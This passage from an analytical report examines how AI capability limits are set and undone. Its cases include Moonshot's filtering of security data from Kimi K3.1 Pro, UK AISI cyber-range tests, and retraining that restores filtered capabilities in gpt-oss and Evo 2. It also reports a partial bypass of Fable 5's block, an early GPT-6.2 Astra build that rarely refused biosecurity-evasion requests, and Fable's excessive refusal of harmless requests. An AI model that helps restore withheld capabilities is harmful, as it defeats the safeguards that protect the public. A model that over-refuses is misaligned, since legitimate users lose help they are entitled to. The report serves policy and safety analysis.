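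Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Fable is unlikely to have supplied much of K3's training data, because K3 was out by mid-July, when Fable had been public for less than three weeks in total. Answers from earlier Claude models are a more plausible source, though the whole explanation is still a guess. Whatever its cause, K3's weakness did not last. Further training raised the model's score on Moonshot's test from 33 to 81 per cent within about three months, even with the security data removed.

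#### Moonshot's reasons

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot never claimed to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, it added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that dangerous capabilities should spread gradually and that open-weight models help defenders, for example by checking old software that nobody else has time to review.

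This standard is relative, so it permits more as other companies' models improve. Moonshot's own figures suggest that the filter served the standard in one respect, by keeping K3.1 Pro from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone can download above that of DeepSeek's model. K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model on the test, and would have scored 4.8 points above it without the filter. The filter did not lower the available level, since an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

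#### The British tests

In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks, which testers call cyber ranges. Neither model could finish the hardest range. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models used the same tools without internet access, and that AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran K3.1 Pro exactly as Moonshot offered it.

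One of the ranges, called Doing Life, imitates a small company's network with standard protections, including antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. A difference of one run could easily be chance, so "comparable" is the right word. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

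K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak. Any refusal training Moonshot had given the model on the subject had no visible effect. The only remaining obstacle was the data filter, which did not stop the model from matching the capability that Anthropic had blocked in Fable six months earlier.

The tests don't measure the filter's effect, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare with the released one. They are relevant to Moonshot's claim that it was following models that were already public. If Moonshot meant Mythos 5, the claim is doubtful, because Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public and Fable blocked its most dangerous uses.

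A limit can also lose much of its value even if nobody defeats it, as happened with the Saudi F-15s once Saudi Arabia had British strike aircraft. Anthropic's block on Fable may be as strong as ever, but an attacker who wants help at about the level of Mythos 5 can now download a different model.

#### Restoring the missing points

Nobody seems to have published a test of how much fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would need to match the unfiltered version. Moonshot wouldn't need to retrain the model if it has kept that version. An outsider would need security texts and probably also practice exercises that a computer can mark, since Moonshot removed both. The costs from the filtering experiments are a poor guide, because good exercises take more work to build than a collection of papers, and a model of this size is far more expensive to train than any in those experiments.

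There may not be much demand for restoring the missing percentage points. Someone who can download a model that solves 81 per cent of the tasks has little reason to pay to retrain it when a rival's model solves nearly 86 per cent.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Filtering has a longer history in biology. Developers of specialised biological models usually publish the weights, and according to Maiwald and colleagues, data filtering has been their preferred safeguard. Unlike Moonshot, the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, and ESM3-open, which models proteins, removed the viral data before training.

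The effect of filtering has been measured in ESM3-open, a protein model that researchers use. A common test of such models is to predict how a mutation, a small change in a protein's sequence, will affect how well the protein works. The model's developers showed that filtering made these predictions much worse for viral proteins but hardly affected them for other proteins, which is the selective loss a filter is meant to produce.

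No such comparison exists for Evo 2, because nobody trained the same model on unfiltered data. Other researchers have since found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of the capabilities the filter was meant to withhold. Without an unfiltered version, they could not tell how much of the loss they had recovered.

A general-purpose model may also acquire a capability that developers kept out of a specialised one. Anthropic asked its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than dedicated protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic cited this result as an example of the growing scientific ability that had led it to block most biology requests in Fable. ESM3-open's developers had used filtering to weaken a similar capability in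 their model's weights, whereas Anthropic's model has the capability and an access control restricts its use.

### How many of these limits anyone has measured

| System | Limit | Measured effect | Attempts to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Access block | ExploitBench: 78% for Mythos 5, 40% for the fallback model | One partial bypass, which Anthropic then blocked |
| Opus 4.7 | Reduction in training, plus access block | No figure in the announcement | None reported for the reduction |
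| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data removed late in training | 90.5% to 81.0% on Moonshot's test | None published |
| ESM3-open | Viral proteins removed before training | Much worse on viral proteins, little change on others | None reported |
| Evo 2 | Viral genomes removed before training | Unknown, no unfiltered twin | Fine-tuning improved some capabilities |

Fable and Mythos are the best comparison in principle, because they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. But Anthropic alone has those weights, so outsiders can test the safeguards only by trying to get past them with prompts.

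K3.1 Pro presents the opposite difficulty. Anyone with enough computing power can download it and try to restore what Moonshot removed, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version and the test that produced the 90.5 per cent score. An outsider could see the model improve at hacking but couldn't tell when it had regained what the filter took away. Moonshot could find out how easily the capability can be restored by retraining the released model on the security data it had left out, and could publish how much of that data the model needed to get back to 90.5 per cent.

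## Release decisions and rules when a limit can be undone

Anthropic could block hacking requests to Fable 5 because it kept the weights, whereas Moonshot was about to publish those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and had to change the model itself. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor use, refuse requests, ban customers and fix faulty safeguards. If it publishes them, it must rely on what they contain on the day of release. It has no equivalent of the technicians and spare parts that gave the United States some control over Saudi Arabia's F-15s.

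OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model released in November 2026, to refuse dangerous biological requests, and ran separate classifiers around the model as a second layer of protection. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both layers before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when the classifiers were switched off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

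Customers would probably never have noticed the fault, because versions with all the safeguards running refused these requests throughout. If the weights had been published, anyone could have run the model without the classifiers, leaving only the faulty layer. The testers found the fault early enough that a developer preparing an open release could have made the same repair. But if they had found it a month after publication, the repair would have reached only people who chose to download the new version.

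Some developers offer an arrangement between these two, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells such a service, called Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends widening access in stages, from a limited group of users to monitored general access and perhaps eventually to open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a step before publication. The host can still monitor customers and cut them off, although customers who can retrain a model can do more harm with it than those who can only ask it questions. The company profits from hosted fine-tuning, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to open release, with each decision based on demonstrated safety.

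Neither proposal settles what evidence should be enough. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify publishing weights. Filtering can justify a claim about the model as released, but a developer deciding whether to publish also needs to know what the model could do after someone retrains it.

### Retraining a model before releasing it

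The direct way to find out whether a limit can be undone is to try retraining the model before release. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would modify the released version first. The OpenAI team therefore trained private copies to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

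The team compared the retrained copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to get a rough idea of the absolute danger. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared the copies with three open-weight models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what the release would add.

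On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. In tests with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Retraining barely improved its hacking, and no model in the comparison could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

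Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so the comparison probably errs slightly on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others. A more worrying gap is that they did not try training gpt-oss on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, although fine-tuning on withheld material restored capabilities in the filtering experiments. They list this omission among their study's limitations.

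They do have some indirect evidence. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in that way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little from further training on biology text. But the result can be explained at least as well by supposing that halving a few datasets withholds almost nothing. If so, it is weak evidence about models trained on strictly filtered data.

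METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see many of the scores but cannot check whether they fall below the thresholds. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's statement, and METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request, which did not change METR's conclusions.

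METR also mentions a case the test left out. A biology company might retrain the model heavily for its own legitimate purposes and publish the result. Other people could then develop that version further with much less money and skill than OpenAI's imagined attacker.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the best one available, each release adds little, but together they raise the best available score by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. Moonshot's standard for K3.1 Pro is open to the same objection.

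At least one later developer has run a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026. It ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the model's worst-case capabilities, using a framework it credits to OpenAI, in addition to its own safety tests and those of four outside organisations. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes tests on versions with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

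Thinking Machines Lab did not regard that finding as sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling might make a harmful capability easier to use, since people can customise the model and give it images and sound as well as text. Even so, its main conclusion was relative to the open-weight models available in July 2026. K3.1 Pro came out about three months later, so a developer applying the same test today could justify releasing a model that is much better at hacking.

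### Who counts as the provider of a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Someone who modifies a published model, for example by retraining it to restore a capability the developer withheld, takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than about one-third of the original training computation, a threshold set by the European Commission.

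Measured recovery costs are nowhere near that. For O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, a third of pretraining is about 183 billion tokens, and the longest fine-tuning attack used about 300 million:

183 billion ÷ 300 million = about 610

The attack would have to be about 600 times larger to make the attacker a provider. Of the safeguards measured, gradient routing took the largest share of the original pretraining computation to undo, but that share was only about 5 per cent, roughly a seventh of the threshold for becoming a provider. These experimental models were far smaller than the leading models that most concern regulators, but the share would have to rise greatly with model size for the attacker to count as a provider.

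The threshold is still defensible, because thousands of companies fine-tune models on their own documents, and a threshold low enough to cover a $50 retraining run would make nearly all of them providers. But computation is a poor guide to danger. A company that made a downloaded model safer with Lee and colleagues' distillation technique, which takes well over a third of the original computation, could become a provider, while someone who spent $50 making another model more dangerous would not.

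The original developer remains the provider of the original model. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, such as Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). It carries the date of Inkling's release, names an authorised representative and has an entry for earlier models on which Inkling depends, which lists none. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of the documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

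A developer has few ways to reduce a risk once the weights are on other people's computers, so an assessment that ignores retraining would miss much of the danger. Someone who restores a capability and uses it to commit a crime is still criminally liable. But anyone whose retraining stays below the one-third threshold does not take on a provider's duty to test the new version before passing it on.

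### What a delay is worth

A limit that retraining will eventually undo can still be useful if the delay gives other people time to prepare. The delay ends when somebody restores the capability and shares the result, or when another freely available model has the same capability, whichever comes first:

useful delay = the shorter of (time until someone restores the capability) and (time until another open model has it)

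Suppose a filter would hold for twelve months, but a rival publishes an equally capable model without a filter after five. The useful delay is five months, and it would still be five months if the filter could hold for ten years.

How much those months are worth depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the owners of vulnerable software repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month:

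share of flaws remaining = (1 − monthly repair rate) ^ months

At a repair rate of 20 per cent a month, about 33 per cent of the flaws remain after five months. At 5 per cent a month, about 77 per cent remain. These figures are too optimistic because real software also gains new flaws all the time, but they suggest that a short delay can help people a lot if they repair flaws quickly and very little if they don't.

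Anthropic tried to use such a period in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use a model of that strength. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it. The method suits software because a maker can send a fix to millions of machines in days. In biology, new vaccines and better laboratory controls usually take years, so the same delay would probably achieve less.

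AISI's test of K3.1 Pro gives one measure of how long the delay lasts for hacking. Mythos 5 was released to selected organisations almost five months before the date by which Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on three simulated networks. This is consistent with the view in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months.

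A single figure for the gap leaves out a good deal of variation. In the comparison that Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, the best open-weight model solved 82.7 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and the best closed model solved 89.5 per cent. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, the scores were 62.1 and 80.0 per cent. The gap can also close suddenly, as it did for hacking between K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. A security team that had planned on a long wait after seeing the July results would have been unprepared.

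Open-weight models gained dangerous hacking capabilities sooner than informed people expected. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected this to happen within a year. K3.1 Pro appeared only two months later, and it had these capabilities without anyone restoring one that had been withheld.

### Vaccine researchers, defenders and censors

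Withholding a capability also takes it away from people who would use it well. A model without knowledge of viruses is little help to a vaccine researcher, and a model that cannot attack software is worse at checking software for weaknesses. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Astral Codex Ten summarises the argument of open-weights supporters as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other organisations have signed an open letter supporting open weights.

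Keeping the weights and blocking requests has the same drawback. The FORTRESS safety test pairs harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless counterparts, which it should help with. In Thinking Machines Lab's results, Claude Fable 5 had the best score of nine models on the harmful requests, 96.0 per cent, but scored only 55.1 per cent on the harmless ones, where every other model scored at least 90. Thinking Machines Lab competes with Anthropic, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it had made Fable's safeguards too broad.

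A developer can give the full model to people it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That works for a hospital or a large security company, but less well for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software and has no institution to vouch for them. It also requires everyone to trust the developer to choose who gets access.

If a model's weights are published, a university laboratory with suitable papers could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter with as few resources as an attacker would need, and it would not have to hide its work. A filter weak enough to fail against an attacker with modest resources is therefore probably too weak to do lasting harm to vaccine research. A much more durable filter would be a better safeguard, but it would also strengthen the objection about lost uses.

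Durability matters in the same way to the objection that these methods could be used for censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for stopping a model from explaining how to build a bomb work equally well on historical facts and political opinions. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at everyone else's expense. In their comparison, filtering the pretraining data takes the most money and skill but makes the deepest change, because the model cannot produce the missing information unless someone supplies it later.

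Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes largely from China. They cite 2024 press reports that Chinese companies remove "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The country's internet regulator reportedly also requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models also give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the public text in that language has already passed through Chinese controls.

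These examples are also a partial reply. Chinese developers were already filtering data and training models to refuse in 2024, before most of the research on making such limits durable, so abandoning that research would not take the basic tools away from censors. Ball and Hackemann regard alignment research as necessary to prevent serious harm, and they call for competition between models, better auditing and public education rather than an end to the research.

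More durable limits could still help censors, because users can often undo censorship now. Wallace and colleagues give several examples of published "uncensored" models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained and released in 2025. If the research on tamper resistance succeeded, a government could order developers to use the resulting methods to suppress the history of a massacre, and retraining like Perplexity's might no longer restore that history.

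Censors may even have the easier task. If the argument from shared skills is right, filtering will hide the names, dates and places of a massacre more thoroughly than it hides a method of attack. But anyone outside the censor's reach can find the missing history in a library and retrain the model on it, while good material on weapons may be scarce.

As a practical safeguard, developers can disclose what they leave out, since users cannot easily notice that something they never knew is missing. Thinking Machines Lab states only that its data preparation for Inkling may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", which could describe a virology filter or a political one. Publishing a complete list of filtered terms could help an attacker assemble the missing material, but a developer could publish the subjects it removed and show the detailed list to an independent auditor. The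 auditor could check that a filter described as covering dangerous viruses did not also remove material about elections.
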